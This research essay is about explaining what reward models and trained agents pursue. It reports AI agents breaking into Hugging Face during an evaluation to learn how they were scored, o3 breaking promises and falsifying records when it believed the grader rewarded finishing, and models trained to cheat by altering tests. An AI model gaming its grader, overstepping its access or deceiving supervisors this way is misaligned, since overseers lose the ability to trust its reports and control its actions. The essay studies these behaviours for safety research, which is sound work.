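In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The obvious explanation was that they were trying to steal the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave this as their goal. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes initially believing this too, before helping to investigate the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

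*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) tried to find out what trained agents were pursuing. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how their test was scored. The score came from a test, not from training, so it was not a reward signal in the strict sense.

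The best evidence for this is that the agents already had a way to work out the correct answer to any task in the test, which they had found and checked within hours of starting to exchange messages. Many were also confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answer. Stolen answers would not have helped them pass that check, but knowing how the scorer worked might have.

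OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule would have had trouble explaining why the agents kept looking, because that behaviour makes sense only given their false beliefs about the scorer.

Some agents also took a risk by ending their own attempts early so that others could find out what happened when the scorer ran. These actions show that the agents valued the information, but not that every agent joined the break-in to get it.

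The investigators' count of stated motives is weaker evidence. They had AI agents label the motives stated by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and one agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
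| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so these figures barely separate the two explanations. When an AI analyst chose one primary motive for each agent, it classified about 60% as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' records. These motives can overlap, because an agent might want to see another's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it. Wijk and colleagues add that many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

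The labels depend on reasoning text, which can misrepresent what drives a model, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The main AI analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the break-in and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better than they were. It is less clear why the analyst would favour one motive over the other, since both involve cheating.

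Missing data could also have misled the investigators. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra explained that an early set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents that had exchanged messages. The team discovered this by picking messages at random and trying to trace each one to its author. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which the team used for its final analysis.

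An informed investigator therefore believed a plausible explanation, "They wanted to steal the answers", and later gave it up as the main one. It wasn't entirely wrong, since many agents did look for solutions. The explanation that replaced it is better supported but not known to be right, so this case isn't a proven error, unlike a wrong choice of goal in Ms. Pacman.

The investigation also did not establish what training had rewarded. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say that when they made judgement calls in drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. On the podcast, Cotra said that OpenAI's own report suggests training had directly reinforced some of the agents' habits,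 such as exchanging messages through unapproved channels. Cotra argued that training could not have reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data and test the effect of removing parts of it. With that access, investigators could have told new copies of the agents that the scorer checked only the answer, then seen whether the agents still looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI used a similar method when it gave two copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents in the break-in, and even its own researchers could no longer access it.

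## Testing an explanation by changing what it names

Reward models are easier to experiment on than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone with a copy of a reward model can change an answer, score it again and see whether the score moves as an explanation predicts. This tests whether the explanation is right, but not how many people would believe it.

### Adding and removing the supposed cause

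Suppose a reward model scores answer A above answer B, and somebody explains that it prefers A because of a property X. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test explanations like this in four steps:

1. Check that X is clearly present in A and absent from B, or much weaker there.
2. Add X to B, changing as little else as possible, and score the result. The score should rise.
3. Remove X from A with the same care and score that. The score should fall.
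4. Pass the explanation only if both scores moved as expected.

Language models do the checking and the editing. Editing in both directions guards against damage from the editing itself. If the editing model makes every text slightly worse, removing anything from A will lower its score, so a test that only edited A would pass explanations that name an irrelevant property. With the two-way test, these explanations would fail because adding the property to B would lower B's score instead of raising it.

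In one of their examples, a user asked for the value of v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to an answer that worked through the problem in two steps and got 24, and 2.4 to an answer that only said 4. The working in the first answer is wrong, but someone who didn't check the algebra could sensibly guess that the model rewards correct working. The first answer's score fell by 3.6 when the researchers removed its step-by-step explanation, and the second's rose by 1.3 when they added one. The reward model was apparently responding to the look of a worked solution.

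He and colleagues count any change in the right direction as a pass, however small. In one example, another user asked why waves are always on land. The higher-scored answer (4.6) corrected the false premise at length and ended by inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The lower-scored answer (−4.2) accepted the premise. Adding a similar invitation to the lower answer raised its score by 2.5, and removing the invitation from the higher one lowered its score by 0.3. The explanation "it prefers answers that invite clarification" therefore passes, although removing the invitation closed less than 4% of the gap between the two answers.

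Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for larger effects. They edit answers along 15 preset attributes and separate the edits that reverse the reward model's preference from those that don't. The invitation would fail this test, because the answer without it still leads by 8.5 points. A reversal is strong evidence that the edited attribute matters, but there may be no edit that produces one. If five properties each contribute a fifth of the gap, changing any one of them won't reverse the preference. A preset list can also omit the real cause.

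Neither threshold suits every purpose. Reporting the size of each change next to the original gap would show readers whether an explanation names the main cause or a minor one.

### How often explanations pass

He and colleagues tried several ways of producing explanations on 300 pairs of answers, with three explanations for each pair. They also measured how well each explanation fitted the reward model's preference by having a language model read the explanation and both answers, without the scores, and choose the answer that matched the explanation better. The table gives the range of results across three reward models.

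| Source of the explanations | Fits the preference | Adding X raised the score | Removing X lowered the score | Passed both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from preset attributes | 72–74% | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 75–79% | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Small models trained to imitate GPT-4o | 61–80% | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% |
| The same models, trained further on test results | 82–92% | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

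GPT-4o's own explanations usually described a real difference between the answers and got its direction right, but most failed at least one editing test. If the percentages cover the same explanations, at least 39% fitted the preference and still failed. Plausible rationalizations would likely produce this pattern, though flawed edits may have caused some of the failures.

He and colleagues give no chance rate, so it is hard to judge how bad 35% is. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, half of all explanations would pass each edit and a quarter would pass both. GPT-4o's explanations pass both edits more than a quarter of the time, but they pass each individual edit less than half the time. An explanation tends to pass both edits or fail both. For one reward model, about 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both and 46% failed both, compared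 with the 25% expected by chance in each case.

An explanation can fail both edits because adding the property it names lowers the reward model's score and removing it raises the score. It can also fail because the edits make no difference to the score. The pass rate expected from coin flips is therefore only a rough baseline. A better one would be the pass rate for edits unrelated to the explanation. The researchers made random edits, but used them to check the quality of their rewriting.

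For the further training, each small model wrote several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. The researchers ran both edits on every candidate, then trained the model to prefer candidates that passed to those that failed. This improved every measure, but more than half of the explanations still failed. Some of the gain could come from the models learning to name properties that are easy to edit, such as bullet points, rather than those that matter most.

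The explanations did help with repairs. He and colleagues examined cases where a reward model disagreed with people, kept the explanations that passed both edits, and found six suspicious preferences. One was for assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". They then trained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the preferred features. On a benchmark of reward hacking, two reward models improved from 70% to about 78%, compared with 75% and 76% after the same amount of ordinary training data. A third gained only one point.

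### Correcting for careless rewriting

Language models often change more than they should. When GPT-4o rewrites a text that contains typos, it nearly always corrects them, whatever the instruction was. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for such side effects by rewriting the text twice. They remove X, put it back, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other:

single-rewrite effect = score(original) − score(X removed)

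corrected effect = score(X removed, then restored) − score(X removed)

Suppose the original answer scores 2.0, the version without X scores 1.7, and the version with X restored scores 1.8. From the first rewrite alone, X appears to add 0.3 points. But the restored version has X again and still scores 0.2 less than the original, so rewriting alone must have lowered the score by 0.2 points. The corrected effect of X is 0.1 points.

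For a text that lacks X, the method adds X and then removes it. It averages the results over many texts, because the side effects of any two rewrites may not match exactly. The average for texts that started with X can differ from the average for those that started without it. For example, adding detail to a bare answer might raise the score more than removing some detail from a rich answer lowers it.

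In one of the researchers' real examples, a carelessly written answer about the history of first-person shooter games, largely in lower case, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, it still scored 0.147. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from GPT-4o tidying the text rather than from the added length.

Reber and colleagues also tested the method where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should fall with typos but not depend on the first letter. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6 because the rewrite also removed the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The first rewrite alone suggests that an initial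 vowel lowers the score by two points, but the corrected estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Across all the reviews, the corrected estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

In another test, they used a program that classifies reviews as positive or not, and measured how much a review's length affected the result. Length should have almost no effect. They then selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As they did this, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, but the corrected estimate hardly changed.

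On real reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects than the corrected method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing answers that also differ in other ways. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases of an earlier model, including its preference for length. The newer model had improved less than plain comparisons indicated, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

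### Separating detail from length

The correction is proven to work on average if two conditions hold. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the rewrite adds X or removes it, and their effect on the score must not depend on X. Fixing typos meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it in both kinds of rewrite.

Removing accurate detail from an answer normally shortens it, and restoring the detail lengthens it again, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of detail also includes a change in length. A reward model that responds only to length would then seem to reward detail. It would also pass He and colleagues' test in both directions, because adding detail lengthens one answer and removing detail shortens the other.

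To separate the two, the editor has to hold length fixed while changing the detail, for example by replacing accurate facts with padding of the same length. It also has to change length while keeping the facts. This takes four versions of each answer. Here are some invented scores, all for rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting cancels out:

| | Without the detail | With the detail |
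|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 120 words | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Deleting the detail from the long answer lowers the score from 1.8 to 1.2, but the other versions show that 0.5 of those 0.6 points came from length. Without those versions, the drop would look like strong evidence that the reward model rewards detail. "It rewards accurate detail" is true of this reward model, but someone who acted on it would neglect length, which has a larger effect.

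The effects might also depend on each other. If detail added 0.1 points to long answers and 0.7 to short ones, no single number would describe its effect. One of He and colleagues' examples suggests that separate effects can also fail to add up. A user asked how many legs a MacBook has, and the reward model preferred an answer explaining that laptops have no legs to an answer of four. Three explanations of this preference passed both edits. Separately adding what each one named to the lower-scoring answer raised its score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, a total of 12.8, although the original gap was 6.7. Perhaps each edit made it clearer that the object was a laptop, so the three explanations partly named the same cause.

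Some properties can't be changed alone. In one of Reber and colleagues' film reviews, the writer calls the film the worst movie but gives it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o's positive version calls it the best but keeps the rating of 2, so the edit also makes the review contradict itself. Neutral text is also hard to edit, and when GPT-4o had to make a question about folding clothes express negative sentiment, it asked whether they should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such failures by reading samples, and they avoid datasets where the property makes little sense.

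Helpfulness is especially hard to test this way because nobody can make an answer more helpful without changing its facts, its clarity or something else about it. Instructions to "add relevant information" and to "be more helpful" may produce different edits, and so test different explanations even if both are labelled "helpfulness".

The effect of length can also depend on the prompt. He et al. grouped the explanations for one reward model into 15 general preferences, including one for plain answers without unnecessary commentary and another for extra text that adds little information. Both could be right, but for different prompts. "It rewards length" would then be true for some prompts and false for others, and an average over all prompts could be near zero and hide both effects.

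### The same bias in different reward models

An explanation that is right for one reward model may be the opposite of the truth for another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several biases in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. To study length bias, they collected three kinds of answer to school maths problems: correct ones averaging 171 words, incorrect ones averaging 184, and padded versions of the correct ones averaging 477. If a reward model's scores depended only on correctness, it would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

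All five models departed from this standard, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance with answers of normal length and often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that the developers overcorrected. Someone who has read that reward models give long answers higher scores would confidently attribute these newer models' choices to a preference for length, when the bias runs the other way.

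A fairly small language model produced the padded answers for this test in a single rewrite, and it may have made them repetitive or confusing as well as long. The newer reward models could therefore be penalising bad padding more than length itself. Rewriting twice is meant to fix this weakness.

Fein and colleagues found that the models agreed more in how they treated uncertainty. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it came with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also tended to reward agreement with the user. On questions where they otherwise scored the right answer highest, they scored a wrong answer above it between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested the wrong one. The explanation "it rewards correct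 answers" would therefore fit these models well except when a user confidently suggested a wrong answer.

The researchers also changed the models' insides instead of the text. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over padded answers and over concise ones, and treated the difference as a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activity h before the model computed its score:

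new activity = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the effect of padding, while accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It worked less well for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models less willing to endorse wrong suggestions without making them less willing to endorse right ones, or causing some other harm. The reward model may not separately represent the property that people want to change in isolation.

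### Removing one cause and strengthening another

A developer who correctly finds that a reward favours length can subtract points for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens next. They trained a small Llama model with the reward

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

where tokens are the words and parts of words that the model writes. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, however, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

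Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain it as pressure moving from one bias to another. Hedges take extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so dropping hedges saves tokens and raises the reward. This is plausible, and the rise in confidence supports it, but the loss of accuracy could have another cause. A model that learns to write less may also leave out working that helped it remember the answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't favour confident answers would help separate the two explanations.

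Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The reason is that training changes which answers the model writes. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the best possible trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

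π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) ÷ β)

where π₀ is the model before training, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour.

Suppose β is 1, the model can either bluff or hedge, and a confident bluff scores two points more than an honest hedge. Training then multiplies the odds of bluffing by about 7.4. A model that bluffed 10% of the time before training will bluff 45% of the time afterwards, but one that bluffed 0.1% of the time will still bluff less than 1% of the time. The reward model and the test set are the same in both cases, so measurements on that set alone can't predict which will happen.

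The remedy is to measure the model's answers after training, checking for other likely biases as well as the one the developers tried to remove. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that one bias had disappeared without another growing. Twelve reported better results from optimised models, but without the full set of checks for side effects.

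The next bias to grow can be hard to guess. Flattery did not change significantly in the researchers' own training runs, though one might have expected a penalty on length to encourage it. When eight language models replied to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

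Editing an answer can show what raises its score, but finding out what a trained model pursues requires changing the model's belief about what earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about the grader, but they had to solve several problems before it worked as a test.

The researchers trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, with roughly 4,600 for each authority's supposed preference. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise the test. Given such a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, and another treated the stated preference as a trap. The documents describe what somebody wants but never how AI models respond, because a model might imitate the behaviour it read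 about, as Anthropic's model may have done in the auditing game.

Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them to please the grader, or might infer that users like them too. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other and then swaps their preferences:

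gap = rate of style f when the grader wants f and the developer wants the opposite − rate of style f when the grader wants the opposite and the developer wants f

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates into log-odds, because a model that already uses a style 95% of the time has little room to use it more.

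Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for every copy. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about one style. In the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. The copy had still moved towards users compared with the original, which suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at identifying which authority it puts first.

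The researchers made 36 copies of o3 at each of four stages of the training run, to cover every combination of authorities and styles. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the user, the leadership or European law. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

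The clearest result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
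| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they said the grader rewarded honesty. In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying records, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

An observer who saw the late version keep its promises under a grader that rewarded honesty might conclude that training had made the model honest. This explanation would fit all the observed behavior, but the model would still break most of its promises once it believed the grader rewarded something else.

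Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for one coding style. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, perhaps because the invented documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

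These results don't show what raised the score in o3's training. A reward function that counted only correct code could still produce a model that attends to its grader's judgment, because doing so is useful in almost any scored task. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks a high score to protect another goal.

Training on the documents also creates a new model, and the conclusions about the original assume that only the intended beliefs changed. Højmark and colleagues support this assumption with tests on models whose training they knew, but they didn't broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated tasks. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In more complicated tasks, models sometimes failed to recall what the documents had taught them. So if a new model showed no gap, the researchers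 couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had failed to use the belief they tried to give it.

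## Changing how people judge explanations

Experiments like these take time, and many people who rely on an explanation have no copy of the model to test, so they will keep judging explanations by reading them. Researchers have tried several ways to make these readers harder to mislead, but almost always with explanations of an AI's advice or decisions rather than its reward signal.

### Asking for predictions instead of ratings

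One way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps people predict what a model will do, since predictions, unlike ratings, can be proved wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020) used this approach in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Students saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and guessed what the model would predict for the altered version. They then repeated the same items with an explanation of the original prediction, and the change in their accuracy measured how much the explanation had helped. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the sensible answer. A test of reward explanations would need a similar precaution, because people tend to guess that a sensible goal was rewarded.

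The 32 students took 39 tests, which covered five kinds of explanation and two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted incomes. Without explanations, the students' predictions were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two kinds of explanation clearly helped. A list of the most influential features raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and a comparison with a typical case raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings for showing why the model made its decision, but didn't clearly improve predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 points. The data can't rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but they don't justify using one in place of the other.

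In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) found that among 286 people who answered questions with an AI's help, those who rated its explanations higher also scored better (p = 0.01). However, participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question and rated the explanations at the end, so some may have rated them highly because they knew they had done well.

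A prediction test can also show that an explanation made people's or models' predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measured how well five language models predicted another model's behaviour with and without its explanations. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and those claims were often false. A detailed explanation can therefore replace a fairly good guess with a bad one, though human readers might respond differently.

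The choice of questions also matters. When Hong and Roth added background facts to a question, their stronger language model could already predict 62.7% of the answers without an explanation, which left less room for an explanation to help. For agents trained by reward, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, choose its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would alter its action. They warn that next actions can be easy to guess, and that asking for the goal makes little sense if the explanation states it.

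That warning applies to most explanations of a reward signal. Someone who has just read "it rewards accurate detail" can repeat it whether or not it is true. A better test is to ask them which of two new answers will score higher, using pairs for which the explanation and its rivals predict different winners, because ordinary pairs would not have exposed the warehouse worker's mistake.

How well an explanation helps people predict an AI's judgements in a test may not show how well it helps them in ordinary use. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 183 people predict an AI's judgements of how fatty various meals were, and 65 others judge the meals themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations were either pictures of similar meals or lists of ingredients. People predicted the AI correctly 64% of the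 time with both kinds, but when people judged the meals themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the ingredients. Preferences also differed between the tasks, as 62% of the people predicting the AI favoured the pictures and 63% of those judging the meals favoured the ingredients.

The objection is less serious for an evaluator whose job is to predict what a reward will encourage than for a manager who glances at the explanation while deciding whether to release a model. A prediction task makes people pay attention to the explanation, and a manager without that task may not.

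### Committing to an answer first

One way to get that attention is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. In one design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

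| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Right answer | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three designs that made people think first | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

The designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, the designs made almost no difference (57% against 56%). The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results are better evidence for making people stop and think than for commitment in particular.

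People who enjoy effortful thinking improved more on the hardest measure, which required finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to about 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone.

These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. If that holds for rewards, people should be less likely to accept a wrong explanation when it comes with a few edited answers and their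 scores than when it is prose alone.

Committing to a guess first could even backfire with a reward signal. Anyone can see the rice on a plate, so an unaided guess about a meal has some value, but one about a reward may only be a guess about what a sensible developer would want. A person who has written down such a guess may then defend it, as participants in the Eurovision experiment may have done. An evaluator who commits to several possible causes and what each one predicts has less reason to defend any of them.

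### Showing the case for rival answers

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed evaluative AI, in which systems give people evidence for and against each possible answer instead of justifying a single recommendation. The person decides which possibilities to examine, and the system need not recommend any of them. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal way to represent the competing arguments, but it is a research agenda, not a trial.

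Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. Each feature x of a house, such as its age, counted for or against a price range h according to

weight of evidence = log(P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h))

A positive weight supports h and a negative one counts against it.

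| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three price ranges, with no answer | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the AI's answer accounted for nearly all of the reduction in wrong agreement. Evidence on the other price ranges helped people recognise when the AI was right. People took about 18 minutes in every group. Showing both sides doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

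Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a larger benefit when 300 people used AI to choose which German law an illegal social media post had broken. Half of them saw one suggested law with a reason, and the other half saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those shown one suggestion chose correctly, compared with 74% of those shown the arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking these four figures at face value, showing the arguments leads to more correct choices overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

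The benefit was clearest for near misses, where the AI favoured a law close to the right one. These errors are the most like a plausible but false explanation. The arguments can't explain all of the benefit, because the researchers had given the wrong law the strongest arguments and some competing laws little more than placeholder text. As in the housing study, much of the gain may have come from not highlighting an answer. The reasons people wrote for their own reports were no better, even when they chose the right law more often.

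Two other trials found no improvement in accuracy. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated whether someone earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against did slightly worse on average than those with no AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence was behind two buttons, and only 63% of people opened it in every round, so an evaluator with a deadline might also skip it.

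In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. AI recommendations didn't change people's accuracy, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes, and the estimated drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI. Benk and Miller say experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of the task, so the study doesn't tell us much about professionals.

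In all of these trials, software supplied a complete list of possible answers, but nobody can list every possible cause of a reward. A language model could write a good argument for each proposed cause, but readers would then be comparing the quality of the arguments, when they need evidence from the reward itself.

### Approving an agent's explanation of its reward

In some methods, a person's verdict on an explanation changes the reward. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The car can't tell from this whether to stop for a dog without a walker, so it shows a person how much each feature counts towards its estimated reward, and the person approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the car shows two explanations from other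 reward functions that might fit the driving, and the person picks the one closer to what they want.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues show that each random comparison should rule out half of the remaining possibilities on average. Seven comparisons would therefore rule out about 99%, assuming the person always answers correctly. If people picked the wrong explanation 10% of the time (an assumed figure), the chance of getting all seven right would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

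In the strict version of the method, a single wrong answer can give the true reward function a probability of zero, and later correct answers cannot restore it. In the version for neural networks, a wrong answer only lowers that probability, so later answers can make up for the mistake. In either version, a wrong approval is harder to recover from than a wrong rejection, because a rejection leads to more questions, while the process stops once the person has approved every explanation.

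People can also approve a misleading explanation without making a mistake. One type of explanation that Mahmud and colleagues tested shows how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether it raises or lowers it. In simulations, it correctly identified dogs as important but couldn't establish whether the car should gain or lose reward for them. Someone who agreed that dogs matter might therefore approve a car that has learned the opposite of what they want.

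Mahmud and colleagues' experiments assume accurate feedback, so they don't measure how often people would approve a false explanation. Measuring that requires showing people explanations already known to be false.

### Measuring a judge with decoys

A decoy explanation is a false one that the experimenter mixes in with true ones. The judge knows that some are false but not which. The experimenter then compares two rates:

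H = true explanations endorsed ÷ true explanations shown

F = decoys endorsed ÷ decoys shown

A judge who endorses 80% of the true explanations may seem reliable, but if they also endorse 80% of the decoys, their endorsement carries no information. Benk and Miller used two standard formulas that separate a judge's ability from their leniency:

ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

strictness: c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

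Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. An ability of zero means the judge can't tell true explanations from decoys, and a negative c means they endorse explanations readily.

Suppose that 36% of the explanations an evaluator receives are true, and that a judge endorses 80% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. Suppose also that 90% of true explanations and 20% of false ones pass a counterfactual test. All of these rates are assumed. The 36% is close to the share of GPT-4o's explanations that passed both of He and colleagues' edits, though passing is not the same as being true. If p is the share of explanations that are true,

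share of accepted explanations that are true = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

| Out of 1,000 explanations | True ones accepted (of 360) | False ones accepted (of 640) | Accepted ones that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Accept what the judge endorses | 288 | 448 | 39% |
| Accept what passes the test | 324 | 128 | 72% |
| Accept what passes both | 259 | 90 | 74% |

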